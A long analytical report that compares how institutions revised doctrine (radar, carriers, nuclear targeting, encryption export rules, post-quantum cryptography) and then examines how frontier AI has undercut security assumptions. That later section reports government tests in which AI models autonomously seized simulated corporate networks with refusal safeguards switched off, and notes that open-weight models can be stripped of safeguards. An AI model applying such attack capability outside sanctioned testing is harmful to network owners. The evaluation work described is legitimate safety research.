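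A more urgent warning came on 2 December, when the *Joint Statement from ONCD, NSA, and CISA on Recent Advances* reported that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The White House's cyber director and the two security agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" and named no algorithms. The NSA told operators of classified systems to speed up their transition at once.

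Valsorda (2026), who maintains widely used cryptographic software, inferred in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* that someone had probably found a way to attack 256-bit elliptic curves with ordinary computers. The NSA had told operators to look for those curves but accepted RSA as a stopgap, and it did not mention any advance in quantum computers. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the NSA's earlier guidance already preferred larger curves and RSA, so the list would look much the same without a new attack. That is a good objection to Valsorda's main clue. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, gives Valsorda some support, noting that the cryptographer Bruce Schneier heard from a reliable source that the most common 256-bit curve was "broken", though cryptographers use that word for attacks that may still be impractical.

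If Valsorda is right, NIST's draft timetable has the order backwards, because it would discourage RSA-2048 after 2030 but allow the 256-bit curves until 2035. Soghoian reports that NIST has promised a more aggressive timetable. If Valsorda is right, the founding premise of elliptic-curve cryptography also failed in 2026, from a cause that the planners of 2015 were not preparing for. The replacements existed anyway, because NIST had designed the competition to find algorithms that resist ordinary computers as well as quantum ones.

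### What made an early change possible

Each institution had a test that could show it was wrong. Tizard was ready to stop building radar stations when the 1936 exercises went badly, and NIST dropped Rainbow and SIKE after outsiders broke them. The British test was better because a controller could count how many bombers the fighters met, whereas years of failed attacks on an algorithm cannot prove that it is strong.

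Both countries worked to deadlines, though Britain did not choose its own. British ministers expected Germany to be ready for war by about 1939, and Britain planned its new aircraft around that date. Nobody knows when a quantum computer will be able to break RSA, so American officials picked 2030 and 2035 partly for convenience. Even so, buyers can write those dates into contracts, and officials have brought some of them forward.

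The people in charge of the change also had little to lose by it. Dowding's command grew as fighters became more important, and NIST writes cryptographic standards whichever algorithm is in them. The NSA had mixed interests, because it also breaks codes and post-quantum encryption will protect foreign messages as well as American ones. It still led the change, though in the 1990s it had fought to limit strong encryption. It may have acted differently this time because its own secrets were at risk and reading everyone else's would not get harder until a quantum computer arrived.

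The Air Staff resisted Britain's change of doctrine because it stood to lose bombers, but the Cabinet could overrule it quickly, and did. No comparable group defends RSA, but millions of organisations have to find and replace cryptography inside equipment that still works, and no government can order most of them to do so. Britain would also learn whether its new doctrine worked as soon as German bombers arrived, whereas a government whose messages an adversary recorded in 2020 may never learn that someone has read them.

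## What predicts whether an institution revises its doctrine in time?

Political scientists have argued since the 1980s about why armed forces change how they plan to fight. Their theories name different causes, including foreign threats, ambitious officers, the structure of government and the cost of the change. All of them can explain a change after it has happened, but a theory is useful beforehand only if it makes a prediction that could turn out wrong.

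Gallo (2018), in *Understanding Military Doctrinal Change During Peacetime*, reviews this work from the viewpoint of a serving US Army officer. He cites a 2006 survey by Adam Grissom that sorted the theories into four schools, which attribute change to relations between civilians and officers, rivalry between services, rivalry within a service, or organisational culture. Nearly all of this research concerns decisions by people at the top, although soldiers in the field also change how they fight. In the Spanish Civil War, for example, German crews fired 88 mm anti-aircraft guns at tanks, while a German army review of 1937 dismissed the gun for that job.

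### Six theories as predictions

Posen argues that armed forces dislike uncertainty and rarely change doctrine on their own. When a foreign threat grows, civilian leaders step in and force a change, usually with the help of a dissenting officer whom Posen calls a maverick. His evidence comes from the years between the world wars, when Germany and Britain changed their doctrines under civilian pressure and France, whose civilians left the army alone, did not. Posen would be wrong if services often changed without civilian pressure, or if civilians intervened in response to a grave threat and doctrine stayed the same.

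Gallo thinks the American record is evidence against the view that militaries revise doctrine mainly when civilians force them to. Between 1945 and 2001 the US Army changed its main doctrine five times, only once during a war, and mostly without civilians forcing it to. The clearest civilian attempt, President Kennedy's campaign to make the Army prepare for guerrilla warfare, failed.

In *Winning the Next War* (1991), Stephen Rosen studied 21 innovations and concluded that change begins within the services, when respected senior officers form a new idea of how to win the next war. They then create a route to promotion for younger officers who practise it, and doctrine changes as those officers reach high rank, which takes about a generation. Two of his three peacetime cases, including the aircraft carrier, took more than 20 years. A major peacetime change in two or three years would therefore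 count against Rosen's theory, as would a new career path that left doctrine unchanged.

Elizabeth Kier argues that how a service responds to changed circumstances depends on its culture, meaning the assumptions its members share about how to do their work. When French politicians cut the length of military service in the 1920s, French officers adopted a defensive doctrine because they believed that short-service conscripts could not manage complicated attacks. Kier argues that an army with different assumptions could have responded differently to the same law. Gallo repeats the historian Douglas Porch's objection that the French officers may have been right about conscripts with little training.

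Deborah Avant compared the US Army in Vietnam, which adapted badly, with the British army in the Boer War, which adapted well. She attributes the difference to whether civilian control was divided. Kennedy could give the US Army orders, but Congress controlled its budget, so officers who disliked the orders could turn to Congress. British officers answered to a single government that had previously rewarded those who adapted. Avant's theory predicts slow change wherever civilian control is divided.

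Owen Coté studied the US Navy's submarine-launched missiles and argued that rivalry between services produces new doctrine. Gallo groups him with Harvey Sapolsky, who reasons that change is painful for a service but losing money and standing to a rival is worse. On this view, two services competing for a mission should produce new ideas, and a service with no competitor should stagnate.

*The Diffusion of Military Power* (Horowitz, 2010) addresses the related question of how new ways of fighting spread between countries. It considers how much each innovation cost and how much an organisation had to change to use it. Rich countries can pay for expensive equipment, but reorganising is hardest for organisations that are old, define their task narrowly and spend little on experiments. Horowitz would expect cheap changes that fit existing routines to spread quickly, and disruptive ones to spread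 slowly even when leaders want them.

### RAND tries to forecast

In the late 1990s the US Army's intelligence staff sponsored research at RAND on how to tell which foreign armies were likely to innovate. Isaacson, Layne and Arquilla (1999), in *Predicting Military Innovation*, took hypotheses from the academic theories and tried them on three cases. These were Israel's armed forces from 1948 to 1982, the North Vietnamese army from 1965 to 1970, and the Chaco War of 1932 to 1935, in which Paraguay defeated Bolivia. They ended up with seven signs that an army would innovate:

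- a serious external threat
- ambitions to change the international status quo
- fewer resources than its opponent
- a cohesive society behind it
- recent failure
- senior officers who champion the new approach
- careers open to reformers

An analyst using the list would first ask whether the country had a reason to innovate, then whether its society would supply the resources, and finally whether its army could use them. The analyst would also have to study the country's strategy, because the list doesn't cover what kind of change to expect.

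Isaacson and colleagues were unsure whether recent failure predicts innovation, because Israel innovated after poor performances in the early 1950s and in 1973, but also after its success in 1956. They rejected the popular ideas that innovation requires civilian intervention or spare money. All three innovators lacked spare money. The researchers left out culture because they thought it had little predictive power.

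All three innovators succeeded, so the cases cannot show how many armies with the same advantages failed. Isaacson and colleagues admit that their framework needs more cases. The Chaco War provides one comparison. Bolivia had nearly three times Paraguay's population, as well as tanks, control of the air and a German military mission. It copied the methods of the leading armies. Paraguay sent out small infantry units with truck-mounted mortars to attack Bolivian supply lines. Bolivian officers knew about the mortars but thought Paraguay had bought them because it could afford nothing better.

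The list predicts revision less well for the institutions in this history. Britain in the 1930s fits it closely, with a growing German threat, a tight budget and a senior champion of fighters in Dowding. But the United States faced its greatest external threat in the nuclear case, where the war plan changed least. That case also had the most powerful champion of any new doctrine, Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara, who backed assured destruction.

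### Five cases side by side

The table uses the most defensible notice date for each case, with the lag running from then until practice or binding policy changed.

| Case | Founding premise | Notice | Change | Lag | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carriers (US Navy) | Big guns decide sea battles | November 1940, Taranto | June 1943, PAC-10 | 2 years 7 months | Replaced the doctrine and gave battleships a supporting role |
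| Cryptography | Strong codes have few makers, all of whom the state can license | June 1993, count of foreign products | January 2000, new export rules | 6 years 7 months | Tried key escrow, then narrowed the controls |
| Counterforce | A first strike can limit damage | 1971, report to Kissinger's committee | None by the end of the Cold War | At least 20 years | Kept the targets and changed the reasons for them |
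| Radar (Britain) | Fighters cannot find bombers in time | February 1935, Daventry | December 1937, Cabinet decision | 2 years 10 months | Replaced the doctrine at home but not for British bombers |
| Post-quantum | Nobody can solve the mathematics behind public keys | Warning in 1994; no quantum machine yet | Began August 2015; deadlines from 2027 to 2035 | Negative if it finishes first | Replacing the algorithms |

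Britain took slightly longer to accept fighter defence than the US Navy took to accept carrier task forces. Yet Britain usually appears in histories as an early mover and the US Navy as a late one. The difference lies in when the enemy arrived. Britain's decision came more than two and a half years before the Luftwaffe's main attack, whereas the Navy's new doctrine came 18 months after Pearl Harbor. An institution revises its doctrine in time if

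notice date + lag < date of the first serious test.

How quickly an institution revises its doctrine depends partly on the institution, but someone else usually determines when that doctrine is tested. Whether the revision comes in time is therefore a poor measure of how well an organisation learns. Britain gained its margin partly because its scientists went looking for evidence in 1934, which gave it earlier notice of the problem.

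### How the theories do

No theory fits all five cases, and each case embarrasses at least one theory.

| Case | Supports | Embarrasses |
|---|---|---|
| Carriers | Rosen, Horowitz | Posen, Kier |
| Cryptography | Posen on civilians | Posen on threat, Kier, Avant |
| Counterforce | Coté | Posen, Horowitz |
| Radar | Posen, Avant | Rosen |
| Post-quantum | Horowitz | Posen, Coté |

Radar fits Posen's theory best, and he used the case himself. The German threat grew, ministers overruled the Air Staff, and Dowding supplied the expertise. But the search began inside the Air Ministry, with Rowe's warning and Tizard's committee, more than three years before the Cabinet imposed its choice. The theory fits the other cases less well. Officers of the Pacific Fleet wrote the carrier doctrine themselves. The NSA announced its move to quantum-resistant algorithms in 2015, without a crisis and almost 11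 years before the White House order that set deadlines. American civilians did overrule the security agencies on encryption exports, but after the Cold War, when the foreign threat had shrunk.

Counterforce is the hardest case for him. Civilians intervened repeatedly under a severe threat, but Soviet nuclear forces stayed at the top of the target list, and some of these civilians wanted more options for attacking them. In the roundtable that Mahnken introduced, Jasen Castillo recalls the Joint Chiefs complaining under Carter that they lacked the forces for the administration's new strategy, which the scholar Janne Nolan summed up as "even more elaborate civilian fantasies".

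Civilians were better at withholding money than at rewriting plans. The British Cabinet funded fewer bombers than the Air Staff wanted, and McNamara capped the missile force at 1,054. Gallo cites Michael Meese's argument that civilians can stop a military innovation more easily than they can start one.

Gallo also found that doctrines change most often when they address a problem that has no solution, because the service keeps trying new answers. Declared US nuclear policy fits this description. It moved from sparing cities in 1962 to assured destruction by 1965, limited options in 1974 and the countervailing strategy in 1980. All four had to make an American threat to defend Europe believable when carrying it out could destroy the United States. Frequent changes in declared policy may therefore mean that an institution has not found a solution.

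Organisational culture explains two of the cases poorly. The American, British and Japanese navies had different traditions and gave their airmen very different amounts of independence, but all three still built their fleets around battleships in 1941. The NSA fought the spread of strong encryption in the 1990s but led the move to stronger encryption after 2015, which a single organisational culture cannot easily explain. Kier could answer that her theory also includes the limits civilians set, and that these had changed. That is a fair reply, but it means the limits explain more than culture does.

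Avant is right that a united government can act decisively. Once the British Cabinet ruled, the Air Staff had no legislature to appeal to, although it still delayed by adding no front-line fighters to its next plan. Divided control in the United States did not have the effect she predicts, because both supporters and opponents of an old doctrine can appeal from one branch of government to the other. Congress required carrier captains to qualify in aviation, which helped the reformers inside the Navy. In the 1990s, the threat of a law on encryption exports helped push the White House to change the rules.

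The best evidence for Horowitz's argument is the post-quantum transition, in which key agreement and signatures moved at very different speeds although the mathematics, the threat and many of the organisations were the same. Key agreement changed quickly because a few browser makers could alter a default setting. Replacing signatures requires certificate authorities, websites and devices to change together, and had hardly begun. Radar also fits the argument, since Germany had sets as good as Britain's in 1939 but had not built the control rooms and reporting system that made them useful.

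Nuclear targeting fits Horowitz's theory least. Rewriting a target list costs very little compared with building a fleet, yet the list survived for decades. Horowitz does not count what the Air Force would have lost if submarines had taken over deterrence, or what presidents feared losing if allies stopped believing in American protection.

### Signs an outsider could look for

An institution is more likely to revise its doctrine in time if it holds realistic trials and has agreed to act on the results, as Britain did with radar and NIST did with its competition. Outsiders can check for this before the outcome is known.

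The American fleet exercises were at least as realistic as the British ones, but no decision depended on their results. Umpires let "sunk" carriers keep operating, which was good for training, and senior officers could each draw the lesson they preferred. In the 1990s the US government did not check whether foreigners could buy equivalent products when it licensed encryption exports, so outsiders ran the tests by breaking 40-bit and 56-bit keys. EFF's machine may have helped to loosen the rules two months later, although the temporary rules for 56-bit products were due to expire that December anyway.

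Trials distinguish the two early movers from the other three cases better than any other sign, but the comparison makes the early movers look slightly better than they should. It is easier to agree to act on a test that is cheap to run and repeat, as the RAF's interceptions over southern England were. Nobody could hold a trial of a nuclear first strike, so planners relied on calculations, and when the results were unfavorable in 1971, the targets stayed the same.

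New promotion routes explain less than Rosen argued. The 1926 law on carrier captains came 17 years before the Navy's new carrier doctrine, which is close to the generation Rosen says such a change takes. By then the men the law had pushed into aviation, such as King and Halsey, were in charge. But Britain changed its air defence in less than three years, too quickly for a new generation to rise, and the RAF passed over Dowding for its top post in 1937. The NSA and NIST seem to have changed course without any new career path. Promotion may matter most where thousands of people have to learn a new way of fighting, and less where a small group can build a system or write a standard.

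A better sign is whether the people who would gain from the new doctrine have their own budget. The Bureau of Aeronautics bought aircraft for the US Navy, whereas the Royal Navy spent two decades asking the RAF for them. Fighter Command was a separate organisation from July 1936. The NSA both breaks other countries' codes and protects American ones, and in the 1990s its codebreaking work shaped its policy on encryption exports. Moving encryption export licences from the State Department to the Commerce Department in 1996 did not loosen the controls, because Clinton's order removed the usual duty to consider whether foreign suppliers already sold comparable products.

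Coté seems to be right that rivalry between services helps, but only if each side can pay for its own ideas. Mitchell's bombing of the *Ostfriesland* threatened to give the Army's airmen the Navy's work, and Moffett used the publicity to get the Navy a Bureau of Aeronautics. The Navy's submarines gave it a reason to challenge counterforce in 1959, but once the Air Force had won control of targeting, the basic plan changed little for more than a decade. The RAF and the Royal Navy were also rivals, but their quarrel over naval aircraft produced little besides poor aircraft.

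*On Optimism About New Military Technologies* argues that American services competing with one another and programme managers looking for money both inflate hopes for new equipment. Its remedies include independent reviews and payment in stages, which would work much as Dowding's demand for a demonstration did.

Secrecy matters less than whether the people with the power to change a doctrine can see the evidence against it. Strategic Air Command kept details of the war plan from the officials responsible for it, and encryption companies often could not learn why the government had refused them a licence. The radar programme was also highly secret, but it moved quickly because the ministers who decided its funding knew about it. Outsiders will find it hard to judge whether decision-makers can see the evidence, since a secret programme that is going well may look much the same as one that is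 hiding its failures.

Outsiders with money at stake did the most to change doctrine in the cryptography case. Software companies were losing foreign sales, or thought they would, and had lobbyists to press the point. No comparable group wanted the battleship gone. Jayita Sarkar, writing in the Mahnken roundtable, criticises Green for neglecting the companies that built bombers and missiles, which often profited from doubts about the nuclear balance. Business pressure therefore predicts change only where the old doctrine is costing companies money, and should predict delay where they profit from it.

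A rival's demonstration can quickly settle a debate over doctrine, but it does not always do so. Taranto, Pearl Harbor and the loss of *Prince of Wales* and *Repulse* convinced most American officers that battleships needed air cover. Japan carried out two of those attacks, yet its leaders still planned for a decisive gunnery battle. In the second half of the 1960s the Soviet Union built missiles much faster than the CIA had expected, but the United States hardly changed its own targets.

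Demonstrations seem to prompt revision fastest when a replacement is ready. In December 1941 the US Navy had no agreed method for fighting several carriers together and needed 18 months to produce one. When AI companies privately reported new attacks on some cryptography in 2026, the NSA could tell operators of classified systems to speed up their transition at once, because the new standards had existed for more than two years. A rival's change of doctrine can also prompt revision. Gallo summarises research by Kimberly Marten Zisk on Soviet officers who began revising their plans after NATO changed its doctrine, without orders from civilians.

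### When fast change weakens a force

The political scientist Kendrick Kuo, in *Military Magic*, challenges the assumption made so far that a short lag is good. He argues that innovation both creates new ways of fighting and destroys old ones, and that a force can destroy more than it creates. The danger is greatest when a service's commitments are growing while its resources shrink. Its leaders then gamble on a radical new method they hope will do more with less, and give up methods that work to pursue it. In war, the new method proves inadequate on its own, the enemy exploits the gap, and units have to relearn what they abandoned.

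Kuo tests this with three comparisons, one of them between the British and German armies, which both developed armoured warfare between the wars. British armoured brigades relied heavily on tanks, with little support from infantry and artillery. In the Libyan desert in 1941 and 1942, German units used tanks, infantry and anti-tank guns together, including the 88 mm guns that their army's review had dismissed. British tanks repeatedly attacked these guns and suffered heavy losses. Kuo argues that Britain innovated too radically, whereas the usual explanation is that conservative generals held the British tank enthusiasts back.

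He also compares the US Air Force and Navy before the Korean War. The Air Force had concentrated on long-range bombers for a nuclear war and let its tactical forces shrink, but in 1950 it had to support soldiers in a conventional war. The Navy had hoped to launch nuclear bombers from a large new carrier. The defence secretary cancelled that carrier in 1949, and the Navy went to Korea with the carriers and aircraft it already had.

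The third comparison is between two designs for US Army divisions. In the mid-1950s the Army adopted the "pentomic" design, which reorganised each infantry division into five self-contained battle groups that could spread out to survive nuclear attacks. Gallo counts this as one of the Army's fundamental changes, which makes it evidence that armies do innovate in peacetime. The Hill's *The fine line between military innovation and empty promises* (2023) describes it as a case of overreach that the Army recognised. A more conventional design replaced it from the early 1960s. No pentomic division ever fought a war, so the harm is harder to establish here than in the desert case.

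Rosen reported in *Winning the Next War* that he had looked for clear cases of harmful innovation in the American services and found none. That is hard to accept given the pentomic division and the Air Force of 1950. These cases also weaken rival theories, because most researchers have picked changes that turned out well and then explained why they happened.

The Signal (2025) summarises a different argument against haste, from Matthew Tattar of the US Naval War College. He thinks rivals copy and counter new weapons so quickly that the advantage of having them first soon disappears. Both Russia and Ukraine now have drones, for example. His argument is persuasive for countries that can survive a first attack. The United States had time to learn about carriers after Pearl Harbor because its shipyards were already building them. But a government cannot catch up once its recorded messages become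 readable.

Kuo's argument does not count against the two early changes in the table. British defence spending was rising in the late 1930s, so Britain did not meet his condition of shrinking resources. It also kept the old capability. The plan that followed the Munich crisis still had 1.7 bombers for every fighter, and the Observer Corps still tracked raids by eye and ear. The post-quantum change has included a similar precaution. Most browsers combine the new key-agreement method with an elliptic-curve one, so an attacker has to break both. That has looked wiser since cryptographers began to doubt both kinds of mathematics within a few days of each other in 2026.

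His argument also implies that the carrier lag, counted from the Panama raid of 1929, includes years when the US Navy was right to wait. If the Navy had scrapped its battleships after the raid, it would have relied on slow, short-range aircraft with light torpedoes, flying from carriers that could not survive a hit. Counterforce planners had no better weapon to wait for at the time, only a calculation that the existing plan could not achieve its aim.

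### How much five cases can show

Five cases are very few for testing six theories and six signs. Suppose each of these 12 candidates were really a coin toss, with no connection to the outcome. The chance that any one of them would sort all five cases correctly into early and late movers is 1 in 32. The chance that at least one of the 12 would do so is

1 − (31/32)¹² ≈ 0.32.

Whether an institution ran realistic trials correctly separates the cases where doctrine was revised in time from those where it was not, but there is roughly a one in three chance of finding a perfect predictor by luck. The case for realistic trials also rests on the record, which shows how a bad result would have changed a decision.

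The cases are also not independent. The NSA appears in two of them, and the approach and outbreak of the same war drove two others. Four of the five are American. The report includes radar and post-quantum cryptography because institutions moved early on them, which makes early movers look more common than they are. In no case did an institution keep an old doctrine under criticism and turn out to be right. Counterforce comes closest, because improved accuracy later restored part of its premise.

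Much of the evidence for the theories also comes from the interwar years. Sapolsky and two colleagues, whom Gallo quotes, see the Second World War as essentially a continuation of the First, in which armed forces finished developing the aircraft and tanks they had already tried in battle. If they are right, the interwar years were unusually favourable to innovation, and lessons from them may not apply to technology that nobody has used in war.

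Other reasonable dates would rearrange the table:

- The US Navy's lag could be anything from 18 months to more than 14 years, depending on which attack or exercise counts as notice.
- Britain's could be 17 months, if the creation of Fighter Command counts as the change, or three years and nine months, if one waits for the first plan with relatively more fighters than the 1923 force.
- The cryptography lag falls to three and a half years if the 56-bit rules of December 1996 count as the change.

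Only counterforce keeps its place as the slowest under any of these choices. One cannot say with confidence which of the others was quickest.

The post-quantum deadlines will test these theories, but nobody can know the result yet. The June 2026 order allows only one more year for signatures than for key agreement. Horowitz would expect a much longer gap, because signatures need far more organisations to change together. Avant would expect trouble if Congress does not fund what the president has ordered. Posen would expect faster progress if the new attacks alarm political leaders enough. Rosen's theory gives no reason to expect either deadline to be met, since no new career path depends on them.

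## Which assumptions of current security policy has frontier AI undercut?

Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, has undercut three assumptions of current security policy. The most weakened is that danger begins when a developer releases a model, because models have already broken into other organisations' computers during tests. The other two, that skilled hackers are scarce and that the computing power behind a model shows how capable it is, still hold in some circumstances, but in fewer than when governments wrote their rules.

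### Skilled attackers and time to patch

Defenders of computer networks have long assumed that few people have the skill to break into a well-run network, and that attackers need time to turn a newly published software flaw into a working attack. In 2019 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) gave federal agencies "15 calendar days" to fix the most serious flaws in systems connected to the internet. A 2021 directive generally gave them two weeks to fix new flaws that attackers were already using. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) made the assumption about skill in a January 2024 assessment, where it expected advanced uses of AI in hacking to stay limited to groups with "significant expertise" and resources.

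Most organisations miss those deadlines. CISA keeps a list of flaws that attackers have already used. In 2025 organisations fully fixed only 26 per cent of them, down from 38 per cent the year before, and the median time for a full fix rose to 43 days, according to Verizon figures reported by CyberScoop.

The best public evidence on how well AI models can attack computer networks comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests them on simulated company networks. Its first such network, The Last Ones, was small and weakly defended. Taking it over required 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps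 on average, against 16 for the next best model. Two years earlier, the best models could barely manage beginners' tasks.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI thinks hacking skills increasingly come from general improvements in programming and autonomy. If so, a developer may make a model better at hacking without trying to. AISI had also underestimated the pace of improvement. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could reliably complete was doubling every eight months, and that by February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months.

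AISI then spent five months building a much harder network, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. Earlier networks had contained a weak path for models to find, but the builders planted none in Zero Energy. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that two OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run.

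| Network | Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | | |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The models were told to gain administrative control of the research division's computers, but not how to do it. They tested their own hypotheses about the defences and built or repaired tools as they went. The fastest run took a little over five hours and cost about $50 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer".

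### How much the test conditions matter

Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists the conditions that made the task easier. AISI had switched off the safeguards meant to make the models refuse such work. Automatic protection ran on the computers, but no person or AI was watching for intruders and responding. A mistake in the network's setup also gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended, so they could skip the first stage of the attack.

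The extra access is the most serious of these problems, because it is unclear from the tests whether the models would have got through that first stage without it. In the tests, the models could still take over a hardened network from a good starting position, which a criminal might get another way, such as by buying a stolen password.

Safeguards protect the public only while the strongest models stay under their developers' control. Developers of open-weight models publish the numbers needed to run them, so an attacker can download one and remove its safeguards. In 2025, open-weight models were six to ten months behind the best closed models at hacking. AISI later found a smaller gap, but its comparison did not cover the big advances that began with Mythos Preview.

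The lack of active defenders matters less for some real organisations than one might hope. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) describes how CISA's testers gained high-level control at two organisations that run essential services, only one of which detected and contained the intrusion. Two cases are too few to show how often this happens, but a network with security staff can still behave much like one without them. Zero Energy's software updates were at least ten weeks old when AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November. That is unimpressive, but not unusual if half of full fixes for known dangerous flaws take more than 43 days.

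The network was simpler than a real one in some respects, since it had no cloud services, employees or old equipment. AISI thinks better software around the models or a human guide could have improved their results. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, though criminals are more likely to use them that way at first.

The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a 39 per cent success rate on hard challenges, up from 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite". That is in some tension with OpenAI's "Critical" rating for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI defines Critical as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real systems without human help, or to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets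 when given a general goal. The Zero Energy results support the second part of the definition better than the first.

### Whether defenders gain as much

The same skills can help defenders find flaws in their own software before anyone attacks it. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that software makers issued patches at record rates in the months after June 2026, and that by late September officials had seen no comparable rise in attacks. AI companies also helped defenders in December by warning privately about weak cryptography, so the owners of the affected systems could start replacing it before the details became public.

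Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argues that attackers will still gain more from AI than defenders. An attacking program gets a clear signal when it succeeds, while a defender often cannot tell whether a measure has worked. A failed attack does the attacker little harm, but a bad patch can shut down the defender's business, so a person has to approve each risky change. Chismon concludes that defenders "simply cannot put AI to work in the same way attackers can". He accepts that AI can already do low-risk work, such as summarising reports of new threats. The NCSC is also developing AI agents to find and fix weaknesses in government networks.

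His argument is persuasive about changes to running systems but weaker about finding flaws, where a defender also gets a clear signal when a test attack works. But a patch protects only those who install it, and it shows everyone else where the flaw was. Record numbers of patches may therefore leave organisations that are slow to install them worse off.

*UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC has seen many more attacks that use AI since September, which it attributes partly to cheap open models and illegal resellers of access to closed ones. The agency said that attackers were exploiting no new weaknesses, but that AI had made them faster and more persistent, and had reduced the margin for error of organisations that neglect basic security.

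Security policy can rely less than before on skilled attackers being scarce. That scarcity no longer protects small, badly defended networks, and April 2026 is a reasonable date to treat as notice of this. It may soon stop protecting better-defended networks too. The premise still holds to some extent where alert defenders can respond, and for the most difficult attacks. Whether defenders have time to patch is contested, because it depends on whether they can install fixes faster as attackers speed up. *US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise* (Satter, 2026) reports that CISA has already cut its shortest patching deadline to three days, partly because hackers are using AI.

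### Training compute as a measure of ability

A compute threshold is a legal trigger based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then assess and reduce the model's risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

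American rules have used a threshold ten times higher. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to tell the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the safety of frontier models, uses the same threshold.

The Commerce Department applied the same threshold to exports in January 2025. Its rule would have required a licence to export the weights of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough computers can run the model. The rule exempted weights that a developer had already published. In May 2025, two days before most of the rule's requirements were due to take effect, the department announced it was rescinding the rule. It objected to the burden on American companies and the harm to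 relations with other countries, but did not question the threshold.

Compute appealed to regulators because companies can count it and can estimate it before training begins. In 2023 it also predicted ability fairly well, since the best models were generally among those with the most training. But a fixed threshold becomes less useful as developers find better algorithms. If the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of g each year, then after t years a model as able as one that once needed 10²⁶ operations needs only

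10²⁶ ÷ gᵗ.

Suppose the computation needed to train a model with a given capability starts at 10²⁶ operations and falls by two-thirds each year. After two years it is about 1.1 × 10²⁵, and after three it is about 3.7 × 10²⁴, which is below even the European threshold. The 40-bit limit on exported encryption failed for a related reason, because it stayed fixed while computing became cheaper.

Developers had already given a warning when the control on model weights appeared. That same month, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and programming tests. Outsiders estimated that its training used well below 10²⁵ operations.

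Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave stronger evidence on 4 December 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year were trained with less than 10²⁶ operations. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports the same. Some of these models advanced the frontier, and many used "considerably less" than 10²⁶ operations. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, added that much of the recent progress had come from better algorithms and that a threshold of 10²⁶ alone could miss capable models.

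The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that Anthropic has argued since June for a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company thinks it trains its models more efficiently than they do. Anthropic benefits from advertising its efficiency, but it is also asking for rules that would cover more of its own products.

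Kaplan's statement covers one company, and "most" leaves room for exceptions. In *backslashN's Shortform*, an anonymous commenter on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026), noted that the figures include both the first and later stages of training. The commenter thought the figures were bad news for proposed international agreements to monitor large computing centres, since smaller, unmonitored ones might soon be enough to train a dangerous model. Another member, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic's largest models could still have used more than 10²⁶ operations. If he is right, a threshold at that level would cover the strongest models but miss others that are nearly as strong.

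Thresholds also leave out the compute that people use to run a model after training. In AISI's April tests, Mythos Preview's performance kept improving as the institute let it process more tokens (the small pieces into which models divide text), up to the test's limit of 100 million. Two people can therefore get very different abilities from the same model, depending on how much compute they use.

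Compute remains a good sign of which companies are at the frontier. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A rule based on a company's total spending would be much harder to avoid by training efficiently, but regulators would learn little from it about which of the company's models were dangerous.

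One alternative is to measure how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies use this measure, called pretraining loss, to set common limits on progress. Unlike a count of operations, it reflects improvements in algorithms. But it does not reflect gains from the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn much of what makes them useful for programming and science.

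Frontier AI has weakened the assumption that training compute tracks ability. European law allows for this better than the American rules did, because its compute threshold is only a presumption. A company can argue that its model is above the threshold but less capable than presumed, and the European Commission can change the threshold or designate a model below it.

### Danger before release

Product laws usually apply when a company puts a product on sale, since that is when customers can misuse it or come to harm. The AI Act follows this approach by excluding research, testing and development of AI models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service".

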